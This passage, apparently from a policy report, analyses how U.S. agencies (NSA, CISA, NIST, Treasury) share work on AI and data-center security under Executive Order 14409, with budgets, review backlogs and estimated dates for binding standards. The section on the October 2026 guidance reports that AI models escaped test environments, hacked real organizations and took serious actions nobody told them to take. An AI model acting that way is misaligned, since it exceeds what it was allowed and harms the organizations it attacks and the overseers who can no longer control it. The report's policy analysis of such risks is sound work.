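NSA and the committee can handle the military systems. CISA can order the Department of Agriculture to remove its controllers. But CISA or the FBI can only warn the Ohio company, and NSA must first agree that the warning won't expose its source. The company must then decide whether to take thousands of servers out of service because of evidence it may never see. BIS might be able to ban further purchases if a foreign adversary controls the manufacturer, but probably not if the spies tampered with an American product on its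 way to the customer.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump gave several of these bodies joint work on the most advanced AI models, known as *frontier models*. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), put the Treasury, NSA and CISA in the lead. It gave them 60 days, until August 1, to finish a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. By the same date, they had to finish a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to some models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

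The order gives NIST a smaller part. The three lead agencies are to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, along with several White House officials. NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order lists the officials NSA must consult on that decision. The list includes the director of CISA and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, but not NIST.

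NIST had already been doing similar work. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after their release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the order largely extends existing industry practice to more federal agencies.

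NIST's AI center also seems to have lost some of its freedom to publish. On June 26, Senator Budd wrote to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the president's science adviser about reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the orders.

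There are good reasons for NSA to lead on hacking. It employs many of the government's best hackers, and a public test of dangerous abilities could help the wrong people. But in 1987 Congress chose a civilian agency to set security standards for ordinary government computers, largely because it didn't want a secret agency making those decisions. The 2026 order doesn't break that law, which doesn't cover commercial AI models, but it puts NSA in charge of a decision that matters a lot to private companies.

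### What the agencies delivered

The order set an earlier deadline, July 2, for a clearinghouse where the government and companies would coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The White House called it Gold Eagle. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an alert from the law firm K&L Gates, dates the launch to July 14, 12 days late. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes it as already operating and housed in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA.

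A White House official said the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House wouldn't disclose what was in it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The order makes the hacking benchmarks classified, and Axios reports that the threshold for covered models is classified too, so a company has to ask whether its next model will be covered.

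People who attended briefings described parts of the framework to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). They said it covers only closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Various officials would review each model, they said, with no single office in charge. The models would be in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who used them.

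That last condition needs the kind of standard the AI Action Plan had requested a year earlier. NIST published its first draft on AI data centers eight days before Axios reported the condition, but the draft doesn't define a high-security environment. The agencies may have a classified definition, or they may have to agree on one with each developer.

The order does little about the companies' own data centers. The framework covers security while the government has access to a model, which lasts at most 30 days, and the order rules out using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory license. The administration did impose a temporary ban that month on foreigners using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 model, an episode the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic," but banning some users doesn't make the model's weights harder to steal.

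### A second set of instructions on data centers

Three days after the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, a separate memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of NSA to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. This work could include information sharing, joint testing and technical help. The officials are to consult the president's science adviser.

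The AI Action Plan named NIST as one of the leaders on security standards for AI data centers, but the Congressional Research Service doesn't include it in its list of agencies. That list adds the Energy Department, which is sensible because the department's laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers and have decades of experience protecting nuclear secrets.

The two groups could divide the work well, with NIST publishing a general guideline and the other group helping individual companies with threats too sensitive to describe in public. But they could also give the same company different advice. The company might then reasonably wait to see which advice ended up in contracts before spending money on either.

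### Laws and budgets

An executive order can tell agencies to work together, but it can't give one agency powers that Congress gave to another. The final section of Executive Order 14409 leaves each agency's legal authority unchanged and makes the work subject to available funds. If CISA and NSA agree on a security measure, CISA still has to order it for civilian agencies, and NSA and the committee have to arrange it separately for national security systems.

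Joint projects also rarely get money of their own. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle uses the government's "existing authorities and resources", and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the next fiscal year. Agencies therefore have to staff it with people whose usual work still needs doing.

Money for AI data-center security would also come through separate congressional subcommittees for NIST, CISA and NSA, each of which wants to see results from its own agency. A manager who lends engineers to another agency's project may have trouble explaining that at a budget hearing.

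### Clearing a shared text

When several agencies put their names on a document, each one's technical staff, lawyers and senior officials usually have to approve it. If five agencies each take two weeks to review the text in turn, one round takes ten weeks, and a change by the fifth agency may have to go back to the first four. Agencies can review a draft at the same time, but someone still has to reconcile five sets of edits.

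When agencies disagree, often nobody below the White House can settle the matter, and the easiest way to reach agreement is to use vaguer wording. For example, one agency may want two people to approve any copying of the model weights, while another worries that its own contractors couldn't comply. Both can sign a sentence that recommends "appropriate approval", which an operator can satisfy in almost any way it likes.

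Documents that name one agency as the lead for an industry require everyone in the government to agree on the choice. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, said in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that this makes it "very difficult to get those documents across the finish line".

### Secret evidence

A standard meant to stop foreign spies should be based on how they work, but much of the information about their methods is classified. Reading it requires a security clearance, which can take months to get, and a work-related reason to see each report. A NIST engineer who drafts a guideline on servers may have neither.

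A clearance lets an engineer read a secret report but not publish what it says, and even an unexplained requirement can reveal its contents. If NIST suddenly advised every operator to inspect one model of coolant pump, the spies who had tampered with that pump would know they had been discovered. The agency that classified the report can agree to release part of it, but its main concern is likely to be protecting the source.

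The usual compromise is to recommend a general measure, such as inspecting all equipment that connects to the management network. This protects the source and may catch other attacks. But it costs more than inspecting one pump, and companies can't judge whether the threat justifies the cost.

The government also has trouble getting information from companies. A 2015 law protected companies from some lawsuits when they shared information about cyber threats. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think tank report, notes that Congress let the law lapse in September 2025 and then extended it only until September 30, 2026. Lawyers at an AI company might well hesitate to approve a long-term information-sharing program when that protection could lapse again.

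### Changes of leadership

New leaders often drop their predecessors' arrangements before replacements are ready. In 2025 the Trump administration ended the process through which companies and agencies discussed threats to critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security introduced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that it was still unclear whether the new process would be better.

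The same thing happened to some of the government's work on AI security. The Congressional Research Service considers some of the tasks in President Biden's October 2023 order similar to some in Executive Order 14409. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and signed the new one 16 months later. The agencies probably still had some of the experts, but they needed new instructions, deadlines and agreements about who would do what.

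### GAO's evidence on joint deadlines

Biden's order required the agencies that lead on each part of the nation's critical infrastructure to assess the risks AI posed there. They had about 90 days, until January 2024, and CISA helped coordinate the work.

All of them submitted their assessments as required. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared them with six activities that a sound risk assessment needs, and none fully covered all six. For example, none measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be, so a reader couldn't tell which risks to deal with first.

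GAO blamed much of this on the Department of Homeland Security's guidance to the agencies, which didn't fully cover the six activities either. A central coordinator can save agencies time, but they may all repeat its mistakes. The assessments also show why an official statement that the agencies met a deadline, like the one about the August 2026 framework, isn't much evidence that they did the work well.

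### The October 2026 guidance

Agencies can sometimes work together quickly. By October 16, 2026, CAISSI, NSA and CISA had jointly published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which covers what AI developers should do when an AI agent takes serious actions that nobody told it to take.

The agencies were responding to recent incidents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had disclosed over the summer that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations. Even if the three agencies started on the first day of summer, they took less than four months to write their recommendations. NIST's supercomputer overlay, which is also voluntary for companies, took a year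 just to go from public draft to final text.

The document was easier to write than a data-center standard. It has only ten practices, and the agencies based them largely on existing cybersecurity advice, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. They labeled it version 1.0 and listed subjects for future work, so they didn't have to settle every question first. They don't appear to have released a draft for public comment. The companies had also disclosed the incidents themselves, so the agencies could discuss the problem without revealing secrets.

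The practices are voluntary, which probably helped the most. No agency had to show that it had the legal power to impose them, estimate their cost or prepare for a lawsuit. Making them voluntary also allowed one text to serve both civilian and national security systems. The NSA (2026) announcement recommends the practices to AI companies and to the people who protect national security systems.

Three agencies with different laws, budgets and secrets can agree on advice within months when the problem is public and urgent. They could probably do the same for some parts of data-center security, such as protecting the network that connects management controllers. Agreeing on shielded walls or limits on outgoing data would be harder, because these cost much more and much of the evidence is secret. A theft of model weights might create the same urgency, but companies have less reason to disclose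 one and may not know it has happened.

### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

Two groups proposed in 2026 that the government choose a lead agency to reduce the confusion, by making AI a *critical infrastructure sector* like electricity or banking. Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government recognizes 16 sectors and gives each a lead agency, such as the Treasury for finance. CISA leads eight of them.

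The American Security Project suggested in June that AI data centers become the 17th critical infrastructure sector, under CISA. It said that no agency was responsible for studying new risks to data centers, coordinating with the industry and leading the response to an attack. Data centers fall under several existing sectors, so different agencies can be in charge of different parts of the same problem.

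The proposal that got more attention was *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), published in August by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation. Its sector would be much larger, covering AI developers and their model weights, data centers, AI chip makers, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. The president would designate the sector, and CISA would lead it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation bases its case on a four-part test that CISA proposed in 2021. Under that test, a sector should consist of things that serve a common function, its disruption should cause severe harm, existing arrangements should be inadequate, and the designation should help. The group argues that AI meets the test because other sectors increasingly depend on models from a handful of developers, so a flaw in one model could affect hospitals, banks and power companies at once.

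According to CyberScoop, a designation would bring security software, up-to-date threat intelligence and help responding to attacks, often free. AI companies would also have one obvious place to call. Jessica Maksimov, one of the report's writers, told CyberScoop that CISA was the best choice because it already works with every other department and has experience running sectors.

Hayden expects agencies to fight over who leads. The Commerce and Treasury departments have had bigger roles in AI policy under Trump, and neither may want to give way to CISA. Supporters of a space sector have had great trouble getting the government to agree on which agency would be responsible for it. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA also starts from a weak position because the White House left it out of the Super Intelligence Force, the AI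 task force that Trump announced on October 4.

A new sector may not be necessary, because under ANCHOR-CI, CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors and call meetings quickly when a new threat appears. This would be much faster than getting every department to agree on a 17th sector, but it would not change how responsibility is currently divided. Kolasky expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to get the designation eventually, but warns against telling them to copy the existing 16 sectors, which are "all over the place" in how they work.

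The designation wouldn't give CISA the power to set binding security requirements. American Security Project describes lead agencies as having authority to set minimum requirements, but a president can't create that authority through a designation. Chemicals, for example, are one of the eight sectors CISA leads, and it used to inspect high-risk chemical plants for security against terrorists. Congress let the law behind those inspections expire in July 2023. CISA remained the sector's lead agency, but the plants no longer had to let its inspectors in. Americans for Responsible Innovation seems to recognize the problem, because it separately asks Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines for AI.

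The critical infrastructure label is also better suited to preventing disruption than theft, because that work is mainly about keeping services running. Data centers need that protection. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But if CISA ran an AI sector the way it runs the others, it might put most of its effort into backup power and recovery plans, and a company could do well on both and still have its model weights stolen.

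## Staff, money and backlogs at NIST

Naming a lead agency for AI security would not give it more engineers. NIST runs two security services that depend on small teams of specialists, and by 2024 both were far behind. The team that approves encryption products has since nearly cleared its queue, but the team that analyzes software flaws gave up on clearing its backlog in April 2026.

### Where NIST's money goes

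Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. That was 60 percent more than the year before, but nearly all of the increase went to *earmarks*, outside projects that members of Congress picked. Money for NIST's laboratories, which write its security documents, fell by $13 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

President Trump had asked for only $832 million. MeriTalk reports that the proposed cuts affected cybersecurity and privacy work. Congress rejected most of the cuts, but the administration proposed similar ones for fiscal 2027. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) describes a shift of money from cybersecurity and standards toward AI.

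| Millions of dollars | 2025 enacted | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 857 | 707 | 844 | 729 | 725 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212 | 37 | 212 | 37 | 212 |
| NIST's own buildings | 88 | 88 | 128 | 88 | 88 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 0 | 663 | 0 | 275 |
| Total | 1,157 | 832 | 1,847 | 854 | 1,300 |

The House version, which Gates and Szakal presented in June 2026, would save the manufacturing programs but give the laboratories slightly less than the president requested.

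Cybersecurity and privacy get about a tenth of the laboratory money. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $88 million and 199 positions for them in 2026, to cover everything from encryption standards to SP 800-53. AI gets $56 million and 93 positions. CAISSI, still listed there as CAISI, receives $11 million of the AI money.

The administration wants to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million in 2027 and add 34 positions, while trimming cybersecurity funding to $85 million. The new staff would mostly test AI models. Two would be hacking specialists and one an "AI Standards Architect", but none of the job titles includes the words "data center".

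Extra money also takes a long time to arrive. By June 2026, NIST was already working on its budget request for the year that begins in October 2027. A manager who concluded from the July workshop that the data-center project needed ten more engineers would probably have to borrow them from other projects or wait more than a year.

### Pay, hiring and departures

NIST lists salaries of $143,913 or $169,279 for nearly all of CAISSI's proposed technical jobs, and plans for no pay raise in 2027. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were advertising many security engineering jobs at roughly $300,000 to $400,000 a year, plus shares. A NIST engineer who knows how to protect model weights could probably double their salary by leaving, though some people will accept less to work in public service.

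Federal hiring has taken about 100 days on average in recent years, and a security clearance can add months. A company can often make an offer within a few weeks. NIST's budget allows for slow hiring by counting the 34 new positions as only 25 full-time workers in the first year. In February 2023 GAO made three recommendations to help NIST recruit and keep staff. One was to track how often it offered incentive payments. All three were still open when NIST sent Congress its 2027 budget request.

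In early 2025 the Trump administration offered federal employees several months' pay to resign. *Embracing ACMVP at a Crossroads*, by the encryption-testing company atsec, describes key leaders leaving NIST afterward, including Matthew Scholl, the longtime head of the Computer Security Division. Positions in NIST's cybersecurity and privacy program fell from 216 in 2025 to 199 in 2026. Many of the lost positions may have been empty already, since the program employed the equivalent of only 179 full-time workers in 2025.

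CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in 2026. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job before White House officials objected to his Anthropic connection. His experience may discourage other AI company staff from joining CAISI, and they know the most about how those companies protect their models.

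### The queue for encryption products

NIST runs its FIPS 140 validation program, formally the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, with Canada's Communications Security Establishment. NIST's *Modules In Process* sets out the steps:

1. The manufacturer hires an accredited private laboratory to test the product.
2. The laboratory sends its report to the program, and NIST usually collects a fee.
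3. The program's staff make a quick check of the report, and the laboratory fixes any problems they find.
4. The report waits for a reviewer.
5. Reviewers read the report and send comments to the laboratory, which may have to run more tests.
6. Once the two sides have settled every comment, the program issues a certificate, normally valid for five years.

Testing takes two to four months, according to *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), a talk from the testing laboratory Lightship Security. The wait for government review has often been much longer. Lawlor counted 23 laboratories and estimated that only about 15 people worked on the program itself.

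By June 2022, NIST was warning of a "significant backlog". The table combines monthly figures from Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, Lawlor's estimate, individual product histories from sec-certs, and NIST's *Modules In Process List*. The measurements are not strictly comparable, but the rise and fall is clear enough.

| Date | Wait | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 6 months | One product that joined the queue that month |
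| October 2023 | 21 months | Government wait under FIPS 140-3 |
| May 2024 | 24 months | Government wait under FIPS 140-3 |
| May 2025 | 11 months | One product that joined that month |
| October 2025 | 13 to 15 months | Lawlor's estimate of time in the queue |
| November 2025 | 5½ months | One product that joined that month |
| November 2026 | Less than a month so far | Nine of the 13 products awaiting review |

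By spring 2024 the program had approved only 19 products under the new standard. In June it began offering *interim certificates* for products that laboratories had submitted before January 2024. These certificates lasted two years instead of five, and reviewers checked products less rigorously, according to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024). There was no guarantee that agencies would accept them.

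Lawlor found that the 2024 measures did not shorten the wait much. The program issued seven certificates in August and September 2025, when it had 236 products on its list. At that rate, it would have needed more than five years to clear the list.

The program then began shorter, focused reviews of simpler products, such as basic encryption software, and aimed to clear the queue by mid-2026. It missed that date but got close by autumn. The list had 244 products in late July, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), and 181 on November 26. About a third of those were waiting for their laboratories to respond, not for the government. Four had been awaiting review since 2025, but all were SK hynix drives, so the cause may be specific to that manufacturer.

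A recent submission shows the improvement. The security company SafeLogic submitted a product on May 19, according to Archer (2026) in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*. Reviewers had finished their first reading by November. But the whole process can still be slow. In March, *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) put the average at 12 to 18 months.

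A very small team cleared most of a two-year queue, apparently in large part by checking some products less closely. That is a reasonable trade for simple software that a laboratory has already tested. NIST also wants computers to check more of the evidence, and NCCoE's *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* announces a draft on how to do it. Neither method would help as much with a data center, where someone has to walk around the building and check whether the guards actually stop people.

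The government shutdown of October and November 2025 lasted 43 days. According to Lawlor, the program's reviewers counted as essential and kept working, but the staff who processed fees did not. A report that needs a fee can't move forward until NIST receives the money, so some new products could get stuck.

### The backlog of software flaws

The National Vulnerability Database is NIST's public list of known software flaws. A new entry may have little more than an identification number and a short description. NIST's analysts *enrich* it by adding a severity score and a list of affected products, so that a company's security software can identify which of its computers have the flaw and which to fix first.

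In February 2024 the analysts stopped enriching most new entries. NIST blamed the growing number of flaws and a change in support from other agencies. It brought in a contractor that spring and expected to clear the backlog by the end of September. But the security company VulnCheck counted about 18,000 unanalyzed flaws that month, and NIST's Harold Booth put the backlog at more than 30,000 in April 2026, as longform.social (2026) reports.

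The analysts enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but submissions grew faster, according to NIST (2026). NIST says submissions increased by 263 percent from 2020 to 2025. It probably means that they reached 2.6 times the 2020 level, since the number of published flaws rose from about 18,000 to about 48,000. In the first three months of 2026, submissions were up by nearly another third. If that growth lasted all year, there would be about 64,000 new flaws in 2026, over 20,000 more than the analysts enriched in 2025. Booth told a conference, "Our ability to keep up is just not there", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

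On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyze every reported security flaw. According to SC Media, it now fully analyzes only flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that NIST classes as critical. It aims to analyze the first group within one business day. NIST lists flaws outside these three groups, including the old backlog, as "Not Scheduled", though anyone can email to request analysis of a particular flaw.

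AI will probably add to NIST's workload, because even fairly weak models can now find software flaws, as SecureWorld notes. AI could also help analyze those flaws, and NIST is developing automated systems for the database. For now, a flaw in specialized software that only private AI data centers use might get no severity score from NIST until someone has already used it in an attack. An operator that relied on the database to decide what to fix first could easily miss the flaw.

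### How many assessors a data-center scheme would need

NIST can leave a published guideline unchanged for years, but a certification scheme needs staff for as long as it exists, and the work grows with the industry. The encryption program also shows that hiring private testers does not remove the bottleneck if a small government team has to review every report.

A long queue would be very expensive for an AI company. If an operator had to wait 13 months for a certificate before switching on a building full of new chips, it would lose more than half of the two years that usually pass between Nvidia's chip generations. A regulator would come under heavy pressure to issue something like the interim certificates after less checking.

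The number of assessors needed is roughly the number of sites times the person-days each audit takes, divided by the years between audits and by the days a year that one assessor can spend on audits. All the inputs below are assumptions, including 150 audit days per assessor per year, which leaves time for travel, training and leave.

| Assumed scheme | Sites | Working days per audit | Years between audits | Assessors needed |
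|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most sensitive sites, light audits | 20 | 100 | 3 | About 4 |
| Large AI data centers, thorough audits | 100 | 150 | 1 | 100 |
| Many sites, with attempted break-ins | 300 | 300 | 1 | 600 |

An audit in the middle row could take six people 25 days each, including the site visit and the report. The 100 assessors would equal half the number of cybersecurity positions at NIST. If a government reviewer spent 20 days on each of the 100 reports, the scheme would need another 13 people, nearly as many as Lawlor counted in the whole encryption program.

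Paying 100 assessors $169,279 each, plus 35 percent for benefits, would cost about $23 million a year, or $230,000 per site. The operator of a multibillion-dollar data center could pay that as a fee without much trouble. Finding qualified assessors would be harder, because an audit team needs to understand firmware, AI chips, shielded walls and how spies recruit staff, and AI companies want to hire many of the same specialists.

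The option in the top row may be the most sensible way to start. Four people are too few to cover all those subjects, so the scheme would have to borrow experts for each visit. But it could begin with the buildings that hold the most valuable model weights.

### Can NIST grow quickly?

NIST has expanded fast before, when Congress wanted it to, and on a much larger scale than a certification scheme with 100 assessors. The CHIPS Act of August 2022 gave the Commerce Department $50 billion to support the American semiconductor industry through a program housed at NIST. By fiscal 2025 the program had the equivalent of 505 full-time workers, nearly three times as many as NIST had for cybersecurity and privacy. By January 2025 it had committed most of the $39 billion meant for factories and equipment.

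But chip companies were eager to work with an office that was giving out billions of dollars, and they would be less eager to work with an inspector. The growth also didn't last. NIST planned for 309 CHIPS workers in 2026 and 207 in 2027. A grant program can shrink once it has awarded most of its money, but a certification scheme would build up a backlog if it lost more than half its assessors in two years.

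CAISI's agreements with AI developers are better evidence that NIST can get access quickly without a new law. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the center test models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld, on a budget of $11 million a year. Companies sometimes gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards so that its staff could look for national security risks.

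NIST could try using voluntary agreements to inspect data centers, as it does to test models, and some companies might welcome a free inspection by people who know what foreign spies do. But a company could stop cooperating, or a new administration could close the center that runs those tests, which still lacks permanent legal standing. Model tests also help companies at little cost. Anthropic, for example, fixed weaknesses that the center had found in its safeguards. Fixing a badly designed building could cost far more, so the companies with the weakest security would have the least reason to invite an inspection.

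## How long an AI data-center standard would take to become binding

Agencies can write a guideline, make a rule and train assessors partly at the same time, so adding up every delay would put the date of a binding standard too late. The table gives estimated dates for three routes, based on how long similar work took. The guideline's dates are measured from SP 800-239, the draft NIST published in July 2026, a year after the AI Action Plan called for a standard. For defense contracts, the slow date is measured from the finished guideline and the fast date from a December 2025 law. The dates for a new law are measured from a guess at when Congress might pass it.

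| Route | Fast date | Slow date |
|---|---|---|
| A finished NIST guideline, voluntary for private companies | October 2028 | October 2029 |
| A condition in Defense Department contracts | December 2029 | October 2033 |
| A new law, and a rule covering all large developers | August 2031 | December 2034 |

The estimates include months so that readers can check the arithmetic. Each is based on only one or two earlier cases and could easily be off by a year or more.

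### A finished guideline: 2028 or 2029

Judging by NIST's work on supercomputers, the July draft is only the first half of the standards the Action Plan called for, although Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* describes it as implementing that call. For supercomputers, NIST first wrote SP 800-223, which described the machines and the threats to them, and then an overlay, SP 800-234, with controls that an operator could apply. The July draft resembles SP 800-223, so AI data centers still need an overlay.

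NIST (2023) gives the date of the first supercomputer draft. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) is the final version. The overlay's dates come from NIST's page for its supercomputer working group.

| Step | Supercomputers | Time since last step | AI data centers at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft analysis | February 2023 | – | July 2026 |
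| Final analysis | February 2024 | 12 months | July 2027 |
| Draft overlay | May 2025 | 15 months | October 2028 |
| Final overlay | May 2026 | 12 months | October 2029 |

The three steps add up to 39 months, which gives the slow date. The fast date assumes that NIST started writing the overlay as soon as it published the July draft, without waiting to finish the analysis. The draft overlay would then come out in October 2027, after fifteen months of writing, and the final one in October 2028. NIST may well be doing this, since one of its July workshop talks was about a "Security Standard Framework" for AI data centers.

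A presidential deadline could bring the date forward. NIST wrote the first Cybersecurity Framework in a year under such a deadline, but most of the content already existed. An AI overlay could borrow from the supercomputer and SL5 overlays, though NIST would still have to decide which attackers the new overlay should stop.

These dates also cover only the machines and their software. Guo and Tomlinson left the rest of the site to a related project, and NIST does not appear to have published a draft for it. If a first draft came out in July 2027 and the work took another 39 months, guidance on physical security, such as walls and guards, would be final in October 2030.

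### A condition in defense contracts: 2029 or 2033

Congress has already told the Defense Department, in section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act, to write security requirements for the AI it acquires. Where feasible, the requirements must build on CMMC, the department's cybersecurity certification program for contractors, so CMMC's history is the obvious guide to how long they might take to become binding.

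The department announced the current version of CMMC in November 2021 and began putting it into contracts four years later. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*, a law firm's briefing, estimates that the purchasing rules needed to carry out a defense act can take two to four years or longer, so CMMC wasn't unusually slow.

The slow date is October 2033, if the department waits for NIST's final overlay in October 2029 and then takes four years. The fast date is December 2029, if the department began work when section 1513 became law in December 2025 and takes the same four years.

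On the fast schedule, the department would hardly have to wait for NIST. CMMC took 25 months to go from announcement to proposed rule. At that pace, an AI rule would be proposed in January 2028, three months after NIST's draft overlay. NIST would finish the overlay later that year, while the department was still answering comments. The department could propose its rule before then because a contract clause doesn't have to name a specific edition. Assessors could also start training on the draft, though they might have to relearn parts of it.

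These dates are for the first contracts. A three-year phase-in like CMMC's would delay full coverage until December 2032 or October 2036. The department could shorten the phase-in considerably for AI, because it would be dealing with a few large developers and their hosting companies.

But a requirement can also stall after it takes effect. Eight months after CMMC began appearing in contracts, the department suspended the next phase. Poireault's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (2026) reports the department's argument that the program had "created prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens". SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) mentions an estimated cost of more than $7 billion for small businesses. The leading AI companies are not small, so they would find it harder to object to the cost, but they could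 argue that security was slowing down AI, which Congress has told the department to take into account.

### A new law and a rule: 2031 or 2034

CIRCIA, the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, is a useful comparison because it applies to companies whether or not they sell to the government. According to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from Wiley Rein, the law gave CISA two years from its signing on March 15, 2022, to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it, or 42 months in all. If the White House takes its full 90 days to review the final rule, until December 30, 2026, the process will have taken about 58 months.

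The rule's target date slipped several times. It moved from October 2025 to May 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA delays cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure*. CISA then had to postpone public meetings planned for March and early April because the Department of Homeland Security ran out of funding, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). By July, the target was September. Many final rules get through White House review in a few weeks, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, but a review that fast would shorten the nearly five-year process by only about two months.

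No law like CIRCIA exists for AI data centers, so both estimates need a guess about when Congress might pass one:

- Fast: Congress adds it to the defense act of December 2027, and the agency meets deadlines like CIRCIA's. Adding 42 months, plus two months before the rule takes effect, gives August 2031.
- Slow: Congress acts in December 2029, and the rule takes as long as CIRCIA's. Adding 58 months and the same two gives December 2034.

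The date of the law is the weakest part of this estimate. A serious theft might persuade Congress to act within weeks, and a law in January 2027 would move the fast date to September 2030. Without a theft, Congress may never pass such a law. A bipartisan Senate bill from October would have the Defense Department create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but the guidance it creates would be only voluntary (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

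The agency wouldn't need to wait for NIST, because even the slow date for the guideline is two months before the agency's fast-schedule deadline to propose a rule. Congress could also save time by making more of the decisions itself. Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026) notes that CIRCIA set out the core duties but left key aspects to the rule. One difficult question was which of several hundred thousand organizations to cover. A law on AI developers could specify who is covered in one sentence. But specifying how to protect a building full of AI chips is much harder than requiring a company to send a report within 72 hours, as CIRCIA does.

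### How fast companies build

Companies can build an AI data center faster than the government can regulate one. President Biden's January 2025 order on building AI data centers on federal land gave companies a year to plan and get permits, and about two more to build and get the sites fully running. Private projects have been faster. The developer Crusoe began building OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, and the first buildings were running about 15 months later. In 2024 xAI got its first large data center in Memphis running in 122 days by moving into an empty factory. Waiting for a grid connection can add years, but a company can use that time to design the building.

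Suppose a company starts planning in January 2027 and follows the schedule in Biden's order. It would break ground in January 2028 and have the whole site running by the end of 2029. On the fast schedule, NIST would publish its draft overlay three months before construction started and the final version nine months after construction started. The first defense contracts with the new terms would appear as the last halls opened. A rule based on a new law would come at least a year and a half after that.

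The delay matters more for some parts of a data center than others.

| Feature | When the company commits to it | What a later change involves |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Before construction | Moving, if the building is too close to a public road or in a risky country |
| Walls, floors and entrances | Early in construction | Emptying rooms to add shielding, and rebuilding entrances |
| Wiring | During construction | Closing one hall at a time to separate networks or reroute cables |
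| Chips | When it orders them, often long before delivery | Buying new ones, if the old ones lack a needed protection |
| Permissions, logging and approvals | At any time | Days or weeks of work by the existing staff |

IAPS warns that some security features cannot be added later. It also expects energy and permit problems to push many data centers outside the West, where they would be especially vulnerable. A later rule on physical security would not fix a poor choice of country.

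A late standard would be easier to apply to chips than to the building, because operators replace chips after several years anyway and often change much of the network at the same time. A standard published in 2029 could still influence the chips in a building finished in 2027. The walls, however, might last 20 years. A company unsure what the government would eventually require could leave space for a guard room and separate cable routes, which costs little during design.

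Even a late standard would apply to data centers built after it took effect. Companies tend to train their best models on their newest chips, so the most valuable model weights may move to new sites fairly quickly. But if the government exempted existing data centers, a company could keep copies of those weights in an older one.

### The argument that a timely standard is unlikely

These dates support a pessimistic argument:

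1. AI data centers need strong protection within a few years.
2. Companies will not pay for it unless someone makes them.
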